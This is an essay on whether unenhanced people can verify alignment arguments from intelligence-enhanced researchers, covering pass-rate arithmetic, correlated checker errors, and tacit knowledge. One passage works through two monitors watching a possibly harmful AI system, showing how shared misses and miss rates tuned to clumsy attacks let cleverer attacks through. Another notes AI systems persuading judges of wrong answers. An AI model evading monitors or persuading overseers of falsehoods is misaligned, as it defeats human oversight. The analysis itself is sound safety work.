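# Legibility requirements for enhanced researchers and the risk of persuasion

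## Why anyone would check the work of enhanced researchers

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity hope that humans with greatly increased intelligence could work out how to make it safe. If they are right that only such people can solve the problem, everyone else will have to decide whether to believe the solution. One possible rule is a legibility requirement, under which nobody relies on an enhanced researcher's conclusion until unenhanced people have independently reconstructed the argument for it. But someone able to solve a problem that defeated all earlier researchers may also be able to lead those researchers, one plausible step at a time, to a wrong answer, and may do so in good faith.

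### The alignment problem and the plan to get smarter

The problem is AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) define it as the challenge of getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe" in *Resources for Chapter 10*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) notes that the leading AI companies already aim to build AI general enough to do anything a human can do. Their engineers train such a system rather than write it line by line. Training rewards behaviour that looks good, which a system can produce for reasons that have little to do with what its makers want. If the system then becomes much more capable than its makers,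 they may discover this mismatch too late to correct it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the problem has a solution and that nobody now alive is likely to find it. In another supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say that humans are not yet at the level of intelligence where thinking they have a solution is strongly correlated with having one. They compare this to alchemy. Believing that you can turn lead into gold should feel different from knowing how to do it with nuclear physics, by knocking particles off lead atoms. A person could in principle notice that difference in himself, but the alchemists could not.

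They argue against handing the problem to AI because an AI able to do what the best human researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and nobody could check whether its proposal was safe. People are a better choice, in their view, because humans come "pre-aligned", with roughly the same basic prosocial motives as one another. Researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might even reach the point where, whenever they expect an idea to work, it does. The evidence that such minds can exist is Einstein, who reached general relativity from a few faint hints in the data, long before satellite clocks showed the discrepancies that the theory predicts.

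Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain and do not offer it as a way to win the race to superintelligence. A large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so that race would have to stop first. Their wider argument is also disputed. Jakub Kraus titled his Lawfare review of their book *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), describes strong amplification in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) as a large gain, "imagine 30 or 50 IQ points", enough to take someone from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. This is the usual measure of how much smarter enhanced researchers would be. IQ scales conventionally have a standard deviation of 15, so the gain equals two to a little over three standard deviations. An *enhanced researcher* is therefore someone whose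 IQ is some 30 to 50 points higher than it would otherwise have been.

That gain is different from the more demanding target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which Benson-Tilsen set in his earlier *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He puts that level at about one person in a trillion. The target describes where a person ends up, so a 50-point gain gets close to it only for someone who would have been exceptional anyway (from 145 to 195, say, which is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean).

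He also defines intelligence broadly, as any ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck. This includes mathematics and engineering, but also judgement, taste, empathy and political charisma. It leaves out kindness and conscientiousness. He concedes that in practice people can only raise what they can measure, which is mostly IQ. Still, the definition matters to anyone who has to check an enhanced researcher's work, because charisma and empathy help a person persuade. Enhancement could raise both along with mathematical ability, without making the person any kinder.

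No enhanced researchers exist yet. The nearest commercial product is embryo selection, and its effects are small. In November 2026, Komando reported in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ gap* that Nucleus Genomics was advertising a 14-point difference within a batch of embryos. That figure compares the best embryo with the worst; one outside analysis put the gain over an average embryo at about 5 points. A scientist at the rival firm Herasight has claimed up to 9, according to John Fechtel's *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026), which also reports serious scientific doubts about whether genes can predict all the traits on offer. Embryo editing is less developed. The startup that Rob Stein profiled in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) is working on disease-causing genes and still has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

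Benson-Tilsen uses a short calculation in the *Overview* to argue that much larger gains are possible. Existing genetic scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so a score correlates with IQ at a little over one third (the square root of 0.12). If repeated selection or editing raised the score by ten standard deviations, IQ should rise by about a third of that, which is 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The calculation assumes that the relationship holds far outside the range in which anyone has observed it. The practical obstacle, as he explained in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025), is that nobody can yet reliably give an engineered cell the right epigenomic state, the chemical settings that control which genes are active, so that it can develop into a healthy baby. Even after that problem is solved, there would be a delay of years while the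 baby grew up.

### Why their word would not be enough

Most of the time nobody needs to reconstruct an expert's reasoning. Passengers fly in aircraft that neither they nor any single engineer could design. This works largely because aircraft failures are visible and people learn from them. Alignment lacks that kind of feedback where it matters most because, as Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022), "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise distinguished between a period when people can observe their failures and learn from them, and a later one when "failure kills the observer". Researchers can run as many tests as they like in the first period, but they still have to argue that the results carry over to the second.

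Some alignment work avoids this difficulty. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods. He distinguishes it from "conceptual" alignment research, where they have less to rely on. A legibility requirement matters most for conceptual research, because an argument may be all that people have to evaluate.

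Yudkowsky and Soares do not think enhanced researchers would be much of a danger. They see no major "human alignment" problem, because augmented humans would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. This assumes that the people start out visibly altruistic, that their intelligence rises only slowly, and that they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares say, it is reasonable to worry about a power grab.

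Benson-Tilsen shares the hope and has drawn up the case against it anyway. Many items in *HIA and X-risk part 2* do not reflect his own beliefs, he warns, though some give him real pause. Several of them bear directly on checking:

- Enhanced people would be unlike anyone whom society has learned to deal with. Other people would be worse at understanding what they were doing, and worse at "detecting when they are mistaken / lying / deceiving / overconfident".
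- A first cohort might form a close community, fail in the same ways at the same time, and check each other's flaws less because its members spoke with one voice.
- Society might trust that cohort too much. Its members might be especially able to persuade society, wrongly, to let them build the dangerous technology.
- Being the smartest people around could make them overconfident and deaf to correction, and those who seek out enhancement may be reckless to begin with.
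- They might be more capable without being wiser. Benson-Tilsen's image is a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength and still has a three-year-old's self-control.

The two accounts disagree less about human nature than about who gets enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares envision a chosen team inside an institution. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access, since he thinks that restricting enhancement to morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He also expects the most feasible method to be genetic changes made before birth, which makes the conditions harder to meet because nobody can tell which embryos will become altruistic people. An institution could still choose among enhanced adults twenty or thirty years later, but it would then be judging the character of people much cleverer than the judges. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a forum post more optimistic than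 most about enhanced people's values, concedes that even after selecting for long prosocial careers and good references from friends, one is "still trusting someone to be Good".

Enhanced researchers could cause trouble without bad motives. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues in favour of enhancement but grants that very smart people can warp their own thinking until they believe false things. Under the heading "Proof by Intimidation", he also lists a benefit that should worry anyone checking their work. If a great many people who were obviously smarter and better informed than today's AI developers nearly all said that the technology was too dangerous to build, the developers would find it hard to keep up their morale. He may be right, but that pressure comes from who is speaking, and it would work just as well if they were wrong.

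Even if enhanced researchers came to know reliably when they were right, the rest of humanity would still have to find that out. A long run of correct predictions in other fields would be good evidence, but those are fields where mistakes show up and people can correct them.

### The argument for the requirement

In this report, the *checker* is the unenhanced person who has to decide whether to accept a conclusion. In *independent reconstruction*, the checker rebuilds the argument from its premises without the author's help, finding and testing each step.

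1. If an enhanced researcher's conclusion is sound, there is an argument for it that someone can lay out in steps.
2. Checkers can independently reconstruct that argument, given enough time.
3. If the conclusion is unsound, the attempt at reconstruction fails, because somewhere the checkers meet a step that they cannot make work.
4. So when a conclusion has passed the test, checkers are justified in relying on it.

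Each of the first three premises is open to doubt. The first is doubtful if good research depends heavily on *research taste*, the trained judgement about which problems, assumptions and approaches are promising, which researchers cannot fully put into words. The second is doubtful because of the *ability gap*, the difference in relevant reasoning ability between the person arguing and the person checking. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives an extreme example, an eight-year-old who must choose an adult to run a company. The child could not be expected to reconstruct a business plan.

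The third premise is the most disputed, and the whole safeguard depends on it. It claims, in effect, that reconstructing an argument is a form of verification. *Verification* is a procedure that would probably have exposed a fatal error if there had been one. *Understanding* is a grasp of how the parts of an argument or theory fit together, and people can understand a theory that is false. A checker can therefore follow every step of a mistaken argument and feel that it all fits together. The hardest case for the premise is the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither its author nor an able critic can locate. Such an argument can pass the check even if no one is lying.

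A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let the *pass-rate ratio* be how often sound arguments pass the check divided by how often unsound ones do:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsound})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a proposal is sound after it passes are the prior odds multiplied by $R$. As an invented example, suppose one in five proposals is sound, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. If 80 per cent of sound proposals and 10 per cent of unsound ones pass, $R$ is 8, and a proposal that passes is twice as likely to be sound as unsound. If 40 per cent of unsound proposals pass instead, $R$ is 2, and a proposal that passes has a one in three chance of being sound. If unsound proposals pass as often as sound ones, $R$ is 1, and the checkers have learned nothing about whether a proposal is sound, even if they worked hard and now understand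 it well.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the top of that fraction, and premise 3 is about the bottom. A check so strict that only 8 per cent of sound proposals and 1 per cent of unsound ones pass has the same ratio of 8, so passing it is equally strong evidence that a proposal is sound, but it rejects 92 per cent of the good work. That is a serious loss, and it may be disastrous if someone else is about to build a superintelligence. Even so, people can keep looking after they reject a proposal, but they may not be able to after accepting a fatally flawed one.

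### Evidence from other kinds of arguer

Nobody has measured either pass rate for enhanced researchers, because there are none to observe. All the evidence comes from other pairs of arguers and checkers, and each differs from enhanced researchers and their checkers in a way that could bias the results.

The most familiar comparison is between experts and laypeople. A layperson has to judge an expert's conclusion without knowing most of what the expert knows, and someone checking an enhanced researcher's work might have to do the same. But experts and laypeople differ mainly in training, which the layperson could in principle acquire. The checkers of alignment proposals would presumably be trained alignment researchers, so a study in which a specialist fools members of the public may make the legibility requirement look worse than it is. The comparison is also biased in the other direction,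 because an ordinary expert works among equally able rivals who are eager to expose mistakes, and a small first cohort of enhanced researchers might have few such rivals.

Mathematics is something like a best case for review. Mathematicians and their referees are closer in training and ability than enhanced researchers and their reviewers would be, and they share an unusually strict standard for what counts as a step in a proof. If false proofs get past competent referees, reviewers will hardly do better with arguments about the motives of future machines. Evidence that referees catch nearly every false proof would be less informative, since alignment has no agreed axioms and much of the dispute is over the premises.

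Experiments with AI systems and human judges have a great practical advantage, because the experimenter can choose questions with known answers, have the system argue for a wrong one, and count how often the judge is persuaded. In some of these experiments, the system is more capable than the judge. But it also differs in kind from a person, since it has read far more than any human, can produce arguments without tiring, and may have been trained on human approval, which is close to being trained to be convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares think such systems differ enormously from people in their motives and in how comprehensible they are, and they expect no similar gap with modestly smarter humans.

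Enhanced and unenhanced people would share a brain design, a condition that the AI experiments can't reproduce. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the same book's website, counts this as an advantage, since humans can usually understand each other's reasoning. If that stays true across a gap of 30 to 50 IQ points, premise 2 is better supported than the AI experiments suggest. The shared design supports premise 3 less, because an enhanced researcher who thinks in a recognisably human way will have a good sense of what other humans find convincing, and the researcher and the checker may both be prone to the mistakes that come naturally to human brains.

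## What independent reconstruction requires

A legibility requirement needs a standard for what counts as reconstructing an argument. There are at least five things that people might demand of an argument before relying on it, and they could all agree to the rule while having different demands in mind:

1. *Publication*: the author makes the argument public.
2. *Following*: a reader can follow it from start to finish.
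3. *Testing*: a reader can test each step.
4. *Rebuilding*: a reader who has only the premises can rebuild the rest.
5. *Rediscovery*: a reader who has only the question reaches the same answer.

Independent reconstruction means rebuilding. To see what it adds, suppose that a company wants to run an AI system that might try to do harm, and an enhanced researcher argues that running it for a year is safe:

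1. Two monitors watch everything the system does, and each misses 1 in 100 harmful actions.
2. A harmful action succeeds only if both monitors miss it.
3. So 1 in 10,000 harmful actions succeeds.
4. The system will attempt at most 100 harmful actions in the year.
5. So the chance that any of them succeeds is at most about 1 per cent.

The error is in line 3, which multiplies 1 in 100 by 1 in 100. That is correct only if the two monitors' misses are independent. If both monitors miss the same actions, 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63 per cent.

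Publishing an argument lets critics look for errors, but doesn't catch any by itself. Someone who merely follows the argument will probably accept line 3, because the multiplication is familiar and the arithmetic is correct. A careful tester asks what justifies each "so" and notices that line 3 needs an assumption the researcher never stated. A rebuilder starts with lines 1, 2 and 4 and has to work out the yearly risk herself. When she tries to combine the two miss rates, she may notice that nobody has told her how often both monitors miss the same action. Or she may repeat the researcher's mistake by multiplying the rates, and report that she has rebuilt the argument.

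Now suppose that the mistake is in line 1, because the company measured the miss rates against clumsy attacks and the system's attacks will be cleverer. The rebuilder starts from this false premise, and so does a tester who checks only whether each line follows from the ones before. A reader given only the question of whether the system is safe to run for a year must find his own premises, so he has a reason to ask where the miss rates came from.

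However, rediscovery checks only the conclusion, because someone can reach it without examining the author's steps. It also can't be the standard for alignment, where unenhanced researchers already have the question and haven't found the answer. Checkers will need some help from the author, and the more of the argument the author supplies as premises, the less the rule requires checkers to work out themselves.

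### Legibility and transparency as writers practise them

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who spot-checks the claims in nonfiction books, calls a work *epistemically legible* if a reader can easily find the claims its conclusions depend on and work out how to check them. She considers being easy to argue with a virtue, separate from being correct. For example, a precise figure for English GDP in 1700, given with the method and tax records behind it, is highly legible even if the author made the number up. She thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's *Mindset* is very wrong, but credits Dweck with describing an experiment so exactly that a critic could object that the intervention changed only three short words.

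It is hard to tell from a first reading whether a book is legible. Van Nostrand followed James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states, without noticing that she couldn't test it, and she expected it to be the easiest book she had ever checked. When she tried to check it two years later, she found that Scott had not defined "state" in the preface, the introduction or the first three chapters.

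Epistemic legibility lets a reader test an argument, but it falls short of independent reconstruction because the author still supplies every step. A reader who tests the steps one at a time may never ask which ones are missing. Van Nostrand's own spot checks are less than a full test, since she uses them to rule out obviously bad work before giving it more time.

Luke Muehlhauser (2017), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended a different standard, *reasoning transparency*, meant to help readers answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He asks writers to open with a summary that links to the fuller argument, and to say which considerations matter most, how confident they are in each major claim, and what support they have for it. The support may be a careful study of several trials or a vague impression from conversations, as long as the writer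 says which.

Reasoning transparency allows an author to leave the argument out. One example Muehlhauser approves of is a judgement that it is "not clearly possible" to build an advanced AI agent that avoids a certain kind of challenge. The authors explain in a footnote that their reasoning is hard to summarise and rests on reading and many informal conversations. Readers learn how much weight the authors put on the judgement and roughly why, but they have no steps to test. The standard therefore guarantees only that readers can follow the author and are told honestly which parts they have to take on trust.

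That may be the right compromise for most work. GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public, included 125 endnotes in its review of one malaria charity, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts should not go to so much trouble. Open Philanthropy decided that explaining nearly all of its thinking was not an appropriate goal for a grant-maker. It considered the goal appropriate for GiveWell, which offers its transparency as a key reason to follow its recommendations. Enhanced researchers would be in GiveWell's position, because they would be asking everyone else to rely on their conclusions. The honest label would also be less useful coming from them, because checkers would struggle to tell whether it was accurate.

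### Premises, time and coaching

A rule that clearly requires rebuilding an argument still leaves much unsettled, including who supplies the premises and concepts. In the monitor argument, the researcher chose to describe each monitor by a single number, its miss rate. A checker who is given two separate miss rates and asked for the combined risk is likely to multiply them.

Software engineers have struggled with the same problem in *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program for the same job, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. They hope that different teams will make different mistakes. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that teams that never speak to each other may still work from the same specification, the document that says what the program must do. If the specification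 is wrong, every version can be wrong in the same way.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two attempts to fix this. One project began with two independent specifications, which the engineers compared mathematically before anyone wrote the program. Another used specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all of them, so their independence was "syntactic only". An enhanced researcher who restates her premises in three ways for three groups of checkers achieves no more independence than that. The first approach would require someone else to formulate the problem, and if the key concepts are new, perhaps only another enhanced researcher could.

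The rule also needs to specify how much time and training checkers get. Knight and Leveson had students write short programs, of between 327 and 1,004 lines, from a complete specification. The students spent an average of about 48 hours on this well-defined problem, which required no new ideas. About 5 of those hours went to reading the specification, 16 to designing and writing the program, and 27 to debugging. Rebuilding an original argument about alignment could take far longer, and if a checker is stuck after six months, someone has to decide whether the argument has failed or the checker needs more time. More training would help, but the people best able to teach a new subject would be the enhanced researchers who invented it, and their students might pick up the researchers' assumptions along with the methods.

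Letting authors try again weakens the check. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of sound arguments and 10 per cent of unsound ones pass, a ratio of 8. Suppose an author may rewrite a rejected argument and submit it to fresh checkers, up to five attempts in all. If each attempt has the same chance as the first, about 41 per cent of unsound arguments eventually pass. Nearly all the sound ones do too, so the ratio falls to 2.4. To prevent this, whoever runs the check would have to limit the number of attempts, or at least count the failures.

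Coaching is the third gap. Knight and Leveson told their students not to discuss the project with one another. They took questions about the specification only by email, in case a casual spoken answer gave something away, and if a question exposed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. Checkers could likewise ask about the premises in writing and all receive the answers, but get no help with the steps.

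But isolation can also let mistakes go unnoticed. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written versions of the software for its 777 aircraft because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. Those conversations are an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Checkers who can't talk freely to the author may similarly never find out that a premise is confused, or that they have misread it.

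There is also little evidence that isolation from the author's reasoning improves review much by itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave AI reviewers 30 pieces of AI-written code and text containing 150 planted errors, and scored them on a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. Reviewers that saw only the finished work scored 28.6 per cent, and those that reviewed it within the conversation that had produced it scored 27.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Song's records have gaps, so this is weak evidence.

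### Independent readers with the same blind spot

A checker who works without the author's help is independent of the author, and checkers who don't confer are independent of one another. Neither kind guarantees that the checkers' errors are *statistically* independent. Errors are statistically independent if one checker missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that another misses it. The case for using several checkers usually depends on statistical independence.

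Suppose each reader misses a fatal flaw 30 per cent of the time. If the misses are statistically independent, five readers all miss it with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that 10 per cent of flaws lie in a blind spot that all the readers share, where nobody ever notices anything, and that each reader's overall miss rate is still 30 per cent. Each reader must then miss about 22 per cent of the remaining flaws, so

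$$P(\text{all five miss}) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.222^5 \approx 0.10$$

About 10 per cent of flaws now get past all five readers, some forty times as many as before. Twenty readers would still miss 10 per cent. Anyone who relied on the first calculation would repeat the mistake in the monitor argument, this time with readers.

The blind spot caps the pass-rate ratio. If the panel of five passes 80 per cent of sound arguments, the ratio is about 330 with independent misses and 8 with the blind spot. Even a panel of a thousand readers that passed every sound argument could not raise the ratio above 10.

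It would also be difficult to detect. Testing readers one at a time gives a miss rate of 30 per cent in both cases. When readers are tested in pairs, both miss the same flaw 14 per cent of the time, compared with the 9 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between one reader's misses and another's is only about 0.26.

Readers don't need a common teacher or a common culture to have correlated misses. Littlewood and colleagues describe models from the 1980s that start from the idea that some parts of a task are harder for everyone. The same mathematics applies to readers. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a reader misses a particular flaw. Even if two readers work entirely separately, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen flaw is

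$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Independence gives only the first term. The second term is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if all flaws are equally hard to spot.

Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separate workers fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed common mistakes before the experiment began. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

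Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their separate failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that the experimenters had analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

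Two of these shared faults show how reasonable such mistakes can look. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so comparing cosines gave the wrong answer in borderline cases. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two arrangements in which they do. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, rather than the specification. Even the program by their most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

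Advocates of N-version programming objected that a more disciplined process would have removed the shared faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had used a more elaborate process to produce 20 programs and had also found that they did not fail independently. It added that different faults can cause failures on the same input. Some of the coincident failures came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs. Two checkers could likewise accept the same bad argument because of different misunderstandings, and comparing what each found difficult would not reveal the problem.

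Separate work can still help. Littlewood and colleagues note that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took the majority output, the average reliability was about ten times better than that of a single program, though some combinations were considerably worse than some single programs. A group of checkers is likely to be better than one, but we can't calculate how much better by multiplying their individual error rates.

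### Correlated errors among AI models

AI systems make it easier to repeat such experiments with many more subjects. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents from several companies write programs in three languages from the original anti-missile specification. On a million inputs, the 48 programs that passed the entry test produced 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

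Majority voting again helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much as in the blind-spot calculation, it removed almost all failures except those the programs had in common. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, and no group failed more than 419 times, although the worst single program failed over 10,000 times. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum.

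*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Test-writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so this comparison probably exaggerates the problem. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for model size and whether the models came from the same company. This is more worrying for anyone selecting checkers, because choosing the best available ones might lower each one's error rate while making their errors more alike.

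The correlation also seems to be worst where checking matters most. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five AI-written programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement expected if their failures had been independent. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This matters here because arguments about superintelligence are mostly about extreme cases that nobody has observed.

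A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single checker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were right were often in the minority. A panel of checkers should therefore investigate a specific objection from one member, even if everyone else is satisfied.

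Human checkers would probably be more varied than this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But missing a flaw differs from making a bad forecast, and the invented blind spot above ruined a panel of five even though it produced a correlation of only 0.26. Alignment researchers who all learned the subject from the same few people might also be more alike than a crowd of forecasters.

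In Song's experiment, two reviews by the same AI model found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. The gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

Human experts can even arrive separately at the same wrong answer. In *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution* (2001), Hayakawa and Kinoshita corrected one of their own calculations about the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. They had overlooked a convention in their algebra software, which made the main term negative instead of positive. Another group had independently obtained a negative value too, so the wrong result had met even the requirement of rediscovery.

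A shared blind spot can be a more serious problem for checkers when the author has already checked her own work carefully. Knight and Leveson suggest that programmers tend to catch their individual slips in testing, so a disproportionate share of the surviving mistakes are ones that everybody makes. Suppose an enhanced researcher shares the blind spot in the earlier calculation but removes 95 per cent of all other flaws before showing anyone her work. She submits far fewer flawed arguments, but about 69 per cent of the remaining flaws are in the blind spot. A panel of five will miss nearly all of those and almost none of the others. If the panel still passes 80 per cent of sound arguments, its pass-rate ratio is less than 1.2, and its approval adds very little to people's existing confidence in the researcher.

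## Whether research taste can be put into steps

Researchers make many decisions by taste, and may have no argument for a checker to rebuild. They drop one approach after an afternoon and spend three years on another, and when a colleague asks why, they may only be able to say that the first one looked unpromising. The legibility requirement works only if somebody turns such judgements into steps or the conclusion holds up without them.

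### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge *tacit*. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a face. People can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers, but few could describe the friend well enough for someone else to do it. Polanyi granted that better tools help. A witness who can't describe a suspect may still assemble a likeness from a police collection of noses, mouths and other features. But she has to recognise the right nose, and she can't explain how she does that.

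Polanyi thought that discovery depends on tacit knowledge from the start. He took up a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can search for the solution to a problem. If she knows what she is looking for, she has no problem to solve, and if she doesn't, she can't expect to find it. Polanyi answered that a good researcher senses something hidden, and senses that she is getting closer to it, well before she can say what it is. If so, researchers already use taste when there are no steps to write down.

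Critics of legibility norms draw a more mechanical comparison with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used a tree search to work through possible continuations move by move, and neural networks to suggest moves and estimate how promising each position was. The search is easy to show because it is a series of board positions. The estimate is a single number that depends on a vast number of settings, which training adjusted over a huge number of games, so nobody can explain it by pointing to particular games.

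DeepMind's results for a later version, AlphaGo Zero, give an idea of how much the hidden part contributes. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues rated players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 when choosing moves without search, close to the 3,144 of the complete early version that had beaten the European champion 5–0. With search, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. The visible part, the search, therefore added a great deal, but it relied on the network throughout to select which continuations to examine.

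A senior researcher's taste may work like the network, formed by many past projects that she can no longer recall one by one. But the network had constant and accurate feedback, because every game of Go ends with a winner, and alignment researchers have had no comparable feedback about superintelligence.

### Three dangers in asking for reasons

The critics' main worry is that researchers who must explain everything will make up explanations. An engineer could have AlphaGo look for a few continuations that agree with the network's estimate of a move and print those as the explanation. The continuations would be real sequences of play and might convince a human player, but they would not be the reason the program preferred the move. A researcher can do the same thing without noticing, by reaching a conclusion by taste and then finding a respectable argument for it. Someone who checks that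 argument is then not checking what made her confident.

An enhanced researcher who confined herself to ideas she could explain at every stage might also do worse research, losing some of the ability that made her worth consulting. A Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would become a weaker player, and so would AlphaGo if its engineers shifted most of its computing power from the network to the search.

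The remaining danger is that people throw away a good intuition along with a bad argument for it. Suppose a researcher has watched a hundred projects and now has a bad feeling about a training method. When asked for a reason, she cites a small published experiment. A checker shows that the experiment was badly designed, and they both drop the worry. The checker was right about the experiment, but they never discussed the hundred projects. Losing an intuition this way would be most serious when it is a warning. However, a legibility requirement doesn't have to cover warnings, because it governs which conclusions people may rely on. A team can pause over an unexplained worry without accepting that it is correct.

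### Experiments on giving reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know what led them to a choice or an idea. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it.

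Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to research. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the answer within a minute. Fewer than a third credited the hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said the solution had come to him with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own thinking, they mostly draw on general theories about what a sensible reason would be.

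The stocking study is weaker evidence than it first appears. Each shopper chose once, so none could have noticed a pattern that appears only across dozens of choices. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that position may have had only an indirect effect. If shoppers looked from left to right and tended to favour the pair they had just seen, a shopper who said the last pair seemed better made may have reported her thoughts correctly.

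Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues removed that ambiguity in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of the switches. When they missed a switch, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and these were as specific, emotional and certain as their reasons for real choices. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen was not wearing any.

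In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers noticed less than a third of the switches. But in a 2013 replication with photographs by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, people noticed 80 per cent of the switches when a trained interviewer had helped them describe how they made the choice. A preference between two strangers' faces is also trivial compared with a conclusion reached after years of work. Still, the lesson for checkers is that an explanation can be sincere, detailed and confident and have nothing to do with how the person decided.

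K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon suggested a partial remedy in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people are fairly accurate when they say what is on their minds during a task, but much less so when they explain afterwards why they did something. If that is right, checkers would learn more about a researcher's real reasons from a notebook she kept as she worked than from the paper she wrote at the end.

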